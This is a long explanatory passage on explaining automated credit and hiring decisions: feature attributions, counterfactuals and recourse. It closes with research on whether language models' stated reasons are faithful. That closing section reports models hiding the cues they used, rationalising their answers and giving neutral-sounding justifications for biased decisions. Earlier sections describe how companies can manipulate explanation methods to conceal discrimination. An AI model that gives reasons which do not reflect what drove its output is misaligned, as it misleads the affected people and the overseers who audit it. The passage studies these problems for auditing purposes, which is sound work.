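For Ana's z, LIME would roughly recover the formula's weights: 0.05, −2 and −0.9. These are slopes, which show how fast z changes with each feature but not how far Ana is from other applicants. Card use has the largest weight partly because of its unit. If the lender recorded it in percentage points instead of as a share, the weight would be −0.02. A list based on slopes is therefore hard to interpret unless the software first puts the features on a common scale.

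If the complex model's output varies irregularly even among cases similar to the applicant's, no weighted sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the random variants and reporting it with the explanation.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives examples of the method helping developers. In one, a classifier trained to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A developer can see from this that the classifier has learned a quirk of the dataset. A person affected by a decision would have more trouble using such a list, because she doesn't know what the model should have relied on.

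### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusing and another showed it as a factor against.

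The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One contained the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, and more still on news articles, where every word is a feature. They disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression, the type of model Ana's lender uses.

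In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and decided which to rely on. They often chose one because of the theory behind its method, because the method was newer, or because the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had faced such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb to resolve them and about a third had no way to do so.

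Some of this disagreement is harmless, because slopes and distances from a reference are different quantities, and two correct calculations can rank the factors differently. But a company that gives a customer a list of "main reasons" rarely has room to explain which quantity it used.

Tests of which list is more faithful can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues examine three common ones. The first checks whether the contributions predict how the output changes when the inputs change. The second removes the listed features and checks whether the model becomes less confident in its result. The third keeps only the listed features and checks whether the result stays the same. The researchers prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to an ambiguity in what a list of features means. It could mean that the result depended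 on these features or that these features were enough to produce it, and a list can be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

There is no agreed standard for choosing a test. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. This would make the lists of factors more consistent, but the methods could agree and still all be wrong.

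### Overlapping features

Lists become less reliable when several features carry the same information. Suppose Ana's lender recorded her missed payment twice, once from the credit bureau and once from her bank, and gave each record half the weight. Her z would not change, but each record would contribute −0.36 relative to the average approved applicant, instead of a single −0.72. Card use, at −0.6, would move to second place, and a notice with two reasons would no longer list the missed payment.

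The usual remedy is to group related features before calculating anything. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, card limit and the share of the limit used as one group, since any two of them determine the third. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that forms groups matching the reasons a lender can give an applicant. The grouping has to come first because, in a complex model, the SHAP value of a group is generally not the sum of its members' values. Grouping also makes the explanation somewhat less precise, since a large contribution from the card group does not show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

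Features in different groups can still be related. For example, higher earners may use less of their card limit. SHAP software often ignores such links when it fills in missing values, so it evaluates the model on combinations of values that rarely occur in real people. But a version of SHAP that takes the links into account can give a large contribution to a feature the model does not use at all, according to earlier work cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

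How much a feature counted in a score is also different from how much information it gives about the borrower. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, low card use looked like strong evidence of reliability on its own, but it added much less to the rest of the record because a clean payment history already provided most of the same information.

### Whether changing a listed factor would help

Someone who reads that her income counted against her will probably conclude that a higher income would help. This is true for Ana's model, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it need not be true for complex models.

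Suppose another lender's model scores people who earn €45,000 slightly lower than people who earn €40,000, and people who earn €60,000 much higher. Ana's income of €40,000 counts against her compared with an income of €60,000, but a raise to €45,000 would lower her score. The contribution of her income reflects how it compares with the reference income, and the score can rise or fall between the two.

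The theorem makes this general. It covers every method whose contributions add up to the difference from a reference and which treats each feature separately when the model does. SHAP is one such method. Suppose someone uses only these contributions to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. If the model can be flexible enough, as neural networks are, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

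where sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two situations. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The proof constructs two models that have identical contributions but behave in opposite ways near the applicant, so nobody can tell them apart from the list.

This is a worst case, and the methods might work better on real models, so the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simple slopes did better on some of the tables, but not reliably. SHAP's contributions can be calculated correctly and still be poor evidence for a question that people naturally use them to answer.

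Linear models are an exception, because a feature has the same effect for every input. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

### Misleading lists

The company that explains a decision usually also controls the model and the explanation method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company can use this control to hide discrimination. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial data, which often looks different from real people's data. A company can build a model that detects the difference and discriminates only against real applicants. The explanations then list harmless features. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack.

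A company that wants to avoid challenges may have a simpler option. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complex model has no single true explanation. The company can therefore try many defensible methods and settings until it finds a list that is hard to dispute. In Ana's table, for example, comparing her with people just above the threshold puts the missed payment last, so a lender that suspected the payment was an error could choose that comparison.

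The way a company prepares its data can affect the list. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that sorting a feature such as age into bands can make it appear less important, even though the classifier is the same. Someone looking for age discrimination could therefore miss it.

### Lists of words

When the input is text, the factors are words or passages, and a list of them needs to be more than faithful to be useful. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested this in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a language model to predict from a case file whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used two methods to extract the passages that mattered most to each prediction. MaRC searches for short passages that preserve the prediction when everything else is hidden. ISR runs several attribution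 methods, including LIME, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

MaRC did well on tests of faithfulness, where higher scores are better. It scored 0.61 for whether the passages it selected were enough to support the prediction and 0.78 for whether the prediction depended on them. Random passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so the prediction depended more on its passages than on random ones, but they were hardly better at supporting it.

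A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to reach it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates with no context. Another expert had picked passages from the same cases by hand, choosing whole paragraphs that kept the order of events.

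The study had only ten cases and one expert judging them, so the exact proportions mean little. It also does not fully settle whether the failures arose because the methods cut useful passages into pieces or because the model relied on details that no lawyer would consider relevant. Either way, someone who wants to know why a system decided against her cannot build an argument on such fragments.

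### Making a list more reliable

A lender can prevent some of these problems by setting its method, feature groups and reference values before it sees any applications, and by disclosing them. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that organisations report such choices and the reasons for them, so that others can examine them. In a notice, disclosing the comparison may take only a few words, such as "compared with applicants who only just qualified". An auditor can then check whether the lender used the same comparison for everyone.

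The lender can also test whether the list is stable by repeating the calculation with other reasonable reference groups and, where the method involves chance, with new random samples. If the main reason changes, the notice should not present any one reason as the main one. Ana's lender could name all three features without ranking them, but this would not work for a model with hundreds of features and a notice with room for four.

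Finally, the lender can check the list by changing the inputs. If it sets Ana's income to €60,000, her z rises to 1.7. Removing the missed payment gives 1.6, and reducing her card use to 40% gives 1.3. All three changes help, so all three factors counted against her. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a more thorough check would need for a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. With ten features, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a small change in a feature noticeably affects the output.

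Changing one factor at a time can still miss factors that matter. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one has no effect, so neither would appear to matter. The lender would have to change both together to see the effect. There are more than three million pairs to try with 2,500 variables, but only 190 with 20 groups.

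Lists of main factors are adequate for models like Ana's, which add together the effects of a few named features, as long as the notice identifies the reference. Such models are also simple enough to read directly. For models built from many decision trees, a list can be a reasonable summary if the lender groups related features and the main reasons pass these checks. That list is a poor basis for advice on what to change, and it cannot on its own prove that the decision was wrong. For models that work on text, images or long transaction histories, a list of the most influential inputs may help a developer find faults, but it will seldom give the affected person a reason she can understand or dispute.

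## Saying what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states what different input would have led to a different result. The CJEU suggested this form of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Unlike a list of factors, it comes from running the model on changed data, so it shows whether a particular change would have helped. Ana's lender could truthfully tell her any of the following:

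- We would have approved your application if you had used 35% of your card limit instead of 70%.
- We would have approved it if your income had been €54,000 instead of €40,000.
- We would have approved it if you had no missed payment on record.

These changes raise Ana's z from 0.7 to 1.4, 1.4 and 1.6, all above the 1.386 she needs. Ana might pay down her card within months, but earning another €14,000 would probably take a new job or several years. If the missed payment is hers, she can only wait for it to drop off her record. If it belongs to someone else, she knows from the third statement what to dispute.

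### Finding the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the smallest change that produces the desired result. Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

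Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the output she needs. The squared term penalizes altered data whose output is far from y′, and the distance d penalizes large changes. The software solves the problem repeatedly, with a larger λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′, and nobody has to interpret the model's inner workings.

To compare euros with percentages, the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

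d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Suppose this is €10,000 for income and 20 percentage points for card use among the lender's applicants. Ana's income would have to change by 14,000 / 10,000 = 1.4 units and her card use by 35 / 20 = 1.75, so the income change is nearer. Another lender might use the same formula but have applicants whose deviations are €7,000 and 25 points. The distances would then be 2.0 and 1.4, and the lender would tell Ana about her card. If more than half of the applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for that feature is zero and the lender has to choose a scale by hand.

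Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call such scales somewhat arbitrary. The scales depend on who else applied, not on how much money, time or effort a change would require of this applicant.

Adding up absolute differences tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to understand. If the differences were squared instead, using the first lender's scale, the nearest answer for Ana that leaves the missed payment unchanged would be an income of about €48,400 together with card use of about 56.6%.

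The search also needs limits on which values are possible. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. When distance was measured by plain squared differences, the search produced fractional and negative values for race. When they allowed only the two values for race in the data, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Rescaling the features removed such results.

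The final counterfactuals also revealed a bias. Both Black students in the example would have needed a higher exam score and a different race to get an average prediction, while the counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged. A counterfactual that changes race is therefore evidence that race affected the result, but race may still have affected the result when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

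### From changed data to practical steps

Ana can read a description of an applicant who would have qualified and still not know how to become one. Software can rule out impossible changes, such as getting younger, but accounting for features that change together is harder.

Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that she needs a higher income might take a better-paid job. That would reset her length of employment, and the lender might refuse her again. If she instead waits for a raise in her present job, both figures improve, so she needs a smaller raise than the explanation stated. An explanation that mentions only income gives her no reason to expect either outcome.

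Causal recourse is meant to solve this by finding the easiest action instead of the nearest data point. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) describes the approach, which Karimi and colleagues developed. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how the features depend on each other. The software simulates an action, calculates its effects on the other features, and checks whether the lender would then approve the application. Suppose every extra €1,000 of income lets Ana cut her card use by two percentage points. A raise of €8,000 would then lower her card use to 54% and increase her z to 1.42, so she would not need the other €6,000.

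*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites researchers who consider causal reasoning essential for advice that achieves the desired result. But lenders rarely know the causal links. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left them out, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and partly because people can also use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. For example, deleting another person's missed payment from Ana's file changes nothing else about her. A plain counterfactual is therefore exact for correcting a wrong entry but only approximate as advice on what to do.

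The same action can also be harder for one person than for another. An applicant who is caring for a parent, for example, may find it harder to change jobs. To tailor its advice, a lender would need to know about people's health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them more control over their lives.

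### Choosing among true answers

Ana would also qualify with an income of €47,000 and card use of 52%, or with many other combinations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that counterfactuals of one basic type always exist, but that there can be very many of them, especially when features can take many values.

As with lists of factors, a lender that can choose among true answers may choose the one that suits it. *Explanation Hacking* (2024), by Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, warns of this in advice for affected people. If Ana's lender suspects that the missed payment is an error, it can tell her to reduce her card use. The advice would work, but she would be less likely to discover the mistake.

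The lender also chooses which better result to explain. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant learns what changes would get her a high-interest loan, though different changes would get her a cheaper one. She may not know that the advice applies only to the high-interest loan.

A company can also build a model to mislead anyone who checks the explanations. Many programs search by changing the applicant's data in small steps, each of which improves the result, so they can settle on a larger change than necessary. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes models that exploit this. With these models, the search appears to find equally demanding changes for men and women, but it finds much easier ones if the data is slightly altered first. The company can make that alteration only for people it wants to favour.

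Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that explanations aim at understanding instead of advice. Barocas and colleagues want decision-makers to at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the affected person's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. For a model as small as Ana's, a simpler remedy is to send her all three statements. If the model has 2,500 variables, the lender still has to select which statements to send, and it should fix its method for selecting them in advance, as it should for a list of factors.

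### Advice that stops working

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and following advice takes time. By the time Ana has reduced her card use to 35%, the lender may require 30%. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed.

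A promise that applicants who follow the advice will be accepted is harder to keep when places are limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example with four candidates for two places. The two rejected candidates follow the advice, improve and reapply, but a stronger newcomer also applies, so one of the two is rejected again.

Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. Suppose Ana owes €1,400 on a card with a limit of €2,000. If the card company doubles her limit, her card use falls to 35% and she qualifies, although she owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay. If many applicants do this, low card use will become a weaker sign that someone will repay. A retrained model might halve the weight on card use from −2 to −1 and lower the constant from 1.0 to 0.55, so that someone with the average card use of 45% scores the same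 as before. Ana's z would then be 0.55 + 2.0 − 0.35 − 0.9 = 1.3, or a 79% chance of repaying, and the lender would refuse her again.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied when advice still works after the model is updated using data from people who followed it. They call advice performatively valid if the best possible updated model also accepts everyone whom the original model would accept after they followed the advice. This must hold however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

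They distinguish the causes of the outcome a model predicts from the effects of that outcome. In their example, a company screens applicants for software jobs. A master's degree makes people better programmers, so it is a cause of being qualified. Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, is an effect of being qualified, and applicants can fake it with tools that submit code automatically.

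Whether advice targets causes or effects depends on the method:

- **Counterfactual explanation:** the nearest data that the model would accept.
- **Causal recourse:** the cheapest action after which the model would accept the person with at least a chosen probability.
- **Improvement-focused recourse:** the cheapest action after which the person would actually be qualified with at least a chosen probability.

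Improvement-focused recourse is the only one of the three methods that never recommends changing an effect. The other two will recommend faking GitHub activity if that is the easiest way to get accepted.

König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The advice may tell people to change an effect, or either the model or the advice may depend on people's earlier values for an effect. The second can invalidate even advice to get a degree.

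The paper shows this with an invented case. Among applicants with a degree, 55% are qualified, and the company accepts them because its threshold is 50%. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to lack what the paper calls autonomy, a trait the model cannot observe. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them will be qualified, because a degree rarely makes up for the missing autonomy. Once these new graduates make up 20% of the training data, the share of qualified people among all applicants with degrees drops to about 43%, so the updated model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

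Such failures cannot occur under either of two conditions, as long as the advice does not involve changing effects. The first is that the unobserved influences are drawn afresh each time, like the weather affecting a patient's mood on the day of an examination. The second is that the same information about those influences can be inferred from a person's data before and after the change. Many simple models meet the second condition, including those where the influences are just added on.

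The team tested the theory with simulations of five kinds of relationship between the variables and with real data on students' first-year college grades. A third of the data for the updated models came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after the update. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates did not change in any setting.

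The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the 80% shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails in practice. They also assumed known causal relationships, which real lenders would have to establish. Even so, they sensibly recommend giving only advice that makes people better qualified. Such advice would also make promises less risky for a lender, because someone who has paid off debt is a safer customer than someone who has only raised her card limit.

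Lenders also have reason for caution because giving people such advice typically makes even the best possible model less accurate. This is how König and colleagues summarise the result of *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024), which compared the expected losses from a model's errors with and without the advice.

### Counterfactuals for contesting a decision

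People who want to contest a decision need different counterfactuals from people who want recourse, because people can rarely change the features that a decision-maker must not use. Huang and Grote conclude that we cannot expect a single statement to serve both purposes.

Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. Software that looks for the nearest change would report only the missing year. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may still use the counterfactual about race to demand a review, because the employer is not allowed to consider race and the result depends on it robustly enough to justify a closer look.

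They also reject the remedy that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose. An explanation that helps Kenji understand the main reason for his rejection might truthfully cite his experience. But if changing only his race would have changed the result, he has grounds for a complaint even if race was not the main reason.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a change that would have reversed the decision. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would invite her to an interview if she were a white man. To find this, someone has to test the attributes together. With k attributes and one alternative value for each, there are up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes to test: 3 for two attributes, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

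Checking every combination takes little computing, and an auditor with direct access to the model could do it. The number of combinations is a much bigger problem for an applicant who depends on what the decision-maker chooses to send her.

Such tests also miss indirect discrimination. If the lender's model has no feature for race, changing Ana's race cannot change the result, even if the model uses her postcode, which largely reveals her race. A finding about one person also does not establish discrimination against a group. Wachter and colleagues consider large-scale statistical analysis a better way to detect group discrimination.

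A model can be reliable in general but wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that counterfactuals can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near a person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision itself.

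Huang and Grote recommend a simpler way to find wrong data, which is to show people the figures held about them and ask whether the figures are correct. A counterfactual might reveal a mistake to Aisha, a mortgage applicant, if the bank told her which debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else.

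### Letting people test their own changes

Huang and Grote propose what-if access, which lets affected people choose counterfactuals themselves and run a limited number of them on the model. A job applicant like Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, could check whether he would have got an interview with a better personality test result, and then whether he would have got one if he were of a different race. The employer could no longer give only the answers that suited it, and the applicant could draw on facts about his life without explaining them to anyone.

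People may not know what to test, just as a patient may not realise which of her habits is causing her headaches. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving applicants access to case workers who know the law, the field and the model. An applicant who has only a few tests could start with the most likely explanation or spread the tests across different kinds of features. Ten tests would be enough to cover every combination of three protected attributes, but not of four.

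One objection is that people may use these tests to game the system. If Ana can see that card use matters, she may raise her limit instead of paying off her debt. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to adapt their behaviour, which could increase inequality over time. These objections apply more strongly to tests of card use than to tests of race or age, which people can't change to get a loan. A decision-maker could therefore reasonably allow more tests of protected attributes than of card use.

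A model's answers can also reveal sensitive information, including about the people whose data trained it. Methods for protecting this information work only if the number of queries is limited.

Companies also worry that people could copy their models. If the lender's tool showed the repayment probability for every test, Ana could work out the formula in four tests. Her own data give a z of 0.7, and raising the income by €10,000 gives 1.2, so the weight of income is 0.05 per €1,000. One more test for each of the other two features would give their weights, and she could then find the constant by subtraction. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that a small number of targeted queries can recover a linear model exactly. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) reports experiments that produced close copies of more complex models with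 100 to 1,000 queries.

A tool that only answers "approved" or "refused" reveals less about the model with each test, and that answer is usually all a person needs to contest a decision. A limit of ten or twenty such tests per application would make it difficult for one person to copy a complex model, although a competitor could still combine the answers that many applicants received. A model as simple as Ana's is hard to keep secret once people can test it.

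The German credit agency SCHUFA, which once defended its method as a trade secret, now lets people calculate their own scores. SCHUFA explains that its new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. People can therefore work out how any change in these criteria would affect their score. SCHUFA says it could offer this only because it simplified the score and reduced the number of criteria.

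Consumers have still complained. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings had dropped when the new score replaced the old one, even though their finances had not changed, and they could not find out why. Others felt forced to consider the score before changing their bank or electricity supplier, because they believed that switching to a cheaper contract would lower it. The cases do not show how common such problems are, but someone who keeps an expensive contract to protect her score has less money to repay a loan.

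## When a language model explains itself

Ana's lender could replace its formula with a language model. An employee would paste in Ana's payslips, card statements, credit record and covering letter, and ask whether to approve the loan. The lender would then have thousands of words to go through instead of a short list of named features. Any of those words could affect the answer, as could the way Ana phrased them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the applicant wrote in a formal tone, which few lenders would think to list as a feature.

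Unlike Ana's formula, a language model can also give reasons when asked. Within seconds it will write a polished explanation that her card use is too high for her income. But it writes reasons the way it writes everything else, by producing words that are likely to come next, so the reason it gives may sound plausible but may not be what produced this refusal.

### What the user may see

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer because it comes first, and the model may need the intermediate steps to solve hard problems. The user often sees only a summary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that developers hold back the full text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous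 information. An applicant who reads a summary cannot tell from it whether it matches the written reasoning, or whether that reasoning matches the calculation that produced the answer.

A user can also ask for an explanation after the model has answered. The model can then use the conversation, including its own answer, but it has no log of how it produced that answer.

Some systems cite sources. For example, an insurer's chatbot might refuse a claim and link to a policy clause. The customer can open the clause and check whether it supports the refusal, which makes a citation more useful to her than most generated reasons. She can't tell whether the clause led to the refusal, but the insurer could find out by removing the clause from the input and asking again.

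Researchers have also built separate tools that describe a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. The tools are mainly for developers and auditors, and an affected person is unlikely to see their output.

### Testing the stated reasons

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something in the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. For example, they might give a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the note probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation would mention the note.

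Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this type in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding that models' written reasoning rationalised answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the written steps had not produced it.

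Developers then began training models to reason at length, and the results improved but were still not good. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint in the prompts. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers to the user, and an affected person is likely to get only the answer.

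Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has added anything to the prompt to bias the answer. A model may say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a separate argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions and found that models trained to reason did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

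An explanation can be unfaithful even when the method it describes is correct. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

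### One CV under two names

The same test works for decisions about people. Suppose an employer has a language model decide whom to interview for a warehouse supervisor job. To check the model, the employer takes 1,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a woman's first name and the other a man's.

| | Man's copy invited | Man's copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's copy invited** | 300 | 45 |
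| **Woman's copy rejected** | 15 | 640 |

The model invites 34.5% of the women's copies and 31.5% of the men's, a difference of 3 percentage points. The results differ in 60 pairs, with only the woman's copy invited in 45 and only the man's in 15. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so some pairs would differ by chance, but each sex should then come out ahead about equally often. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand such tests, so the name affects the results.

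The employer then reads the model's reasons in those 60 pairs. In one pair, the model rejected Lukas because he "has limited experience of leading larger teams" and invited Laura because she "brings solid team leadership". Both comments refer to the same line of the same CV, but each sounds reasonable on its own. If the reasons mention the name or gender in only 4 of the 60 pairs, then in the other 56 they leave out something that was shown to affect the results.

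This still doesn't prove that Lukas lost his interview because of his name. The man's copy came out ahead in 15 pairs, so about 15 of the 45 pairs that went the other way may also be due to chance, and the texts don't show which ones. The employer could run each of Lukas's two copies twenty times to see whether his own result depends on the name. Without such a check, he might spend a year gaining leadership experience that his CV already showed.

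### Results in hiring and lending

Arcuschin and colleagues automated this procedure. One language model read 30 sample applications and proposed details that might affect the decision. Software then produced versions with each detail added or removed, and the team counted how often the decision changed. They reported a detail as an unverbalized bias if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning mentioned it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions, which may or may not be unfair.

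Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Details missing from the stated reasoning influenced every model's decisions. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women, and the effects of unmentioned details were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points.

In one loan case, the team added a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version because of the applicant's debt relative to income. It approved the other because, according to its reasoning, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

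The researchers tested the procedure by instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide this in its reasoning. The procedure found 85% of the hidden preferences. Its main weakness is that an edit can change more than the intended detail. A language model rejected 42% of the proposed details for this kind of problem, but some flawed ones may have passed.

The procedure also counts a statement that a factor is irrelevant as a mention of that factor. In loan cases, Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the financial assessment. The procedure could therefore miss the effect of a factor that is called irrelevant in the reasoning. A model's statement that gender or race played no part in a decision needs testing as much as any other reason it gives.

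Telling a model not to discriminate does not reliably prevent discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, while the models gave neutral-sounding justifications. Removing names did not solve the problem, because a college affiliation was enough to produce a difference.

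Other experiments found preferences in the opposite direction. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models anonymised CVs, set in Singapore, that differed in details such as languages and hobbies. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations may have increased the bias, so an employer can't assume that requesting reasons leaves the decision unchanged.

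In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in versions for men and women. On average, the estimates for the men's versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher. Much of the gap came from descriptive words that also differed between the versions, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When the team made those words identical, the name, title and pronouns still raised the man's estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. These details rarely changed how warm or assertive the written recommendations sounded, so someone who compared only the recommendations could easily have missed the difference in estimated pay.

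The direction of these effects varies with the model, the task and the prompt, so an organisation can't correct for them by assuming that its system favours a particular group. It has to test the system it uses, with its own instructions and typical applications.

### When the reasons are informative

Explanations from language models are not worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer sees a case, the model's answer and a second case that differs in one or two features, and predicts the answer to the second case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

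gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, or 30%. The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

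The observers were five other language models, so the figures measure how much information the explanations contain, not how much a person would learn from them. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation misled all five. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

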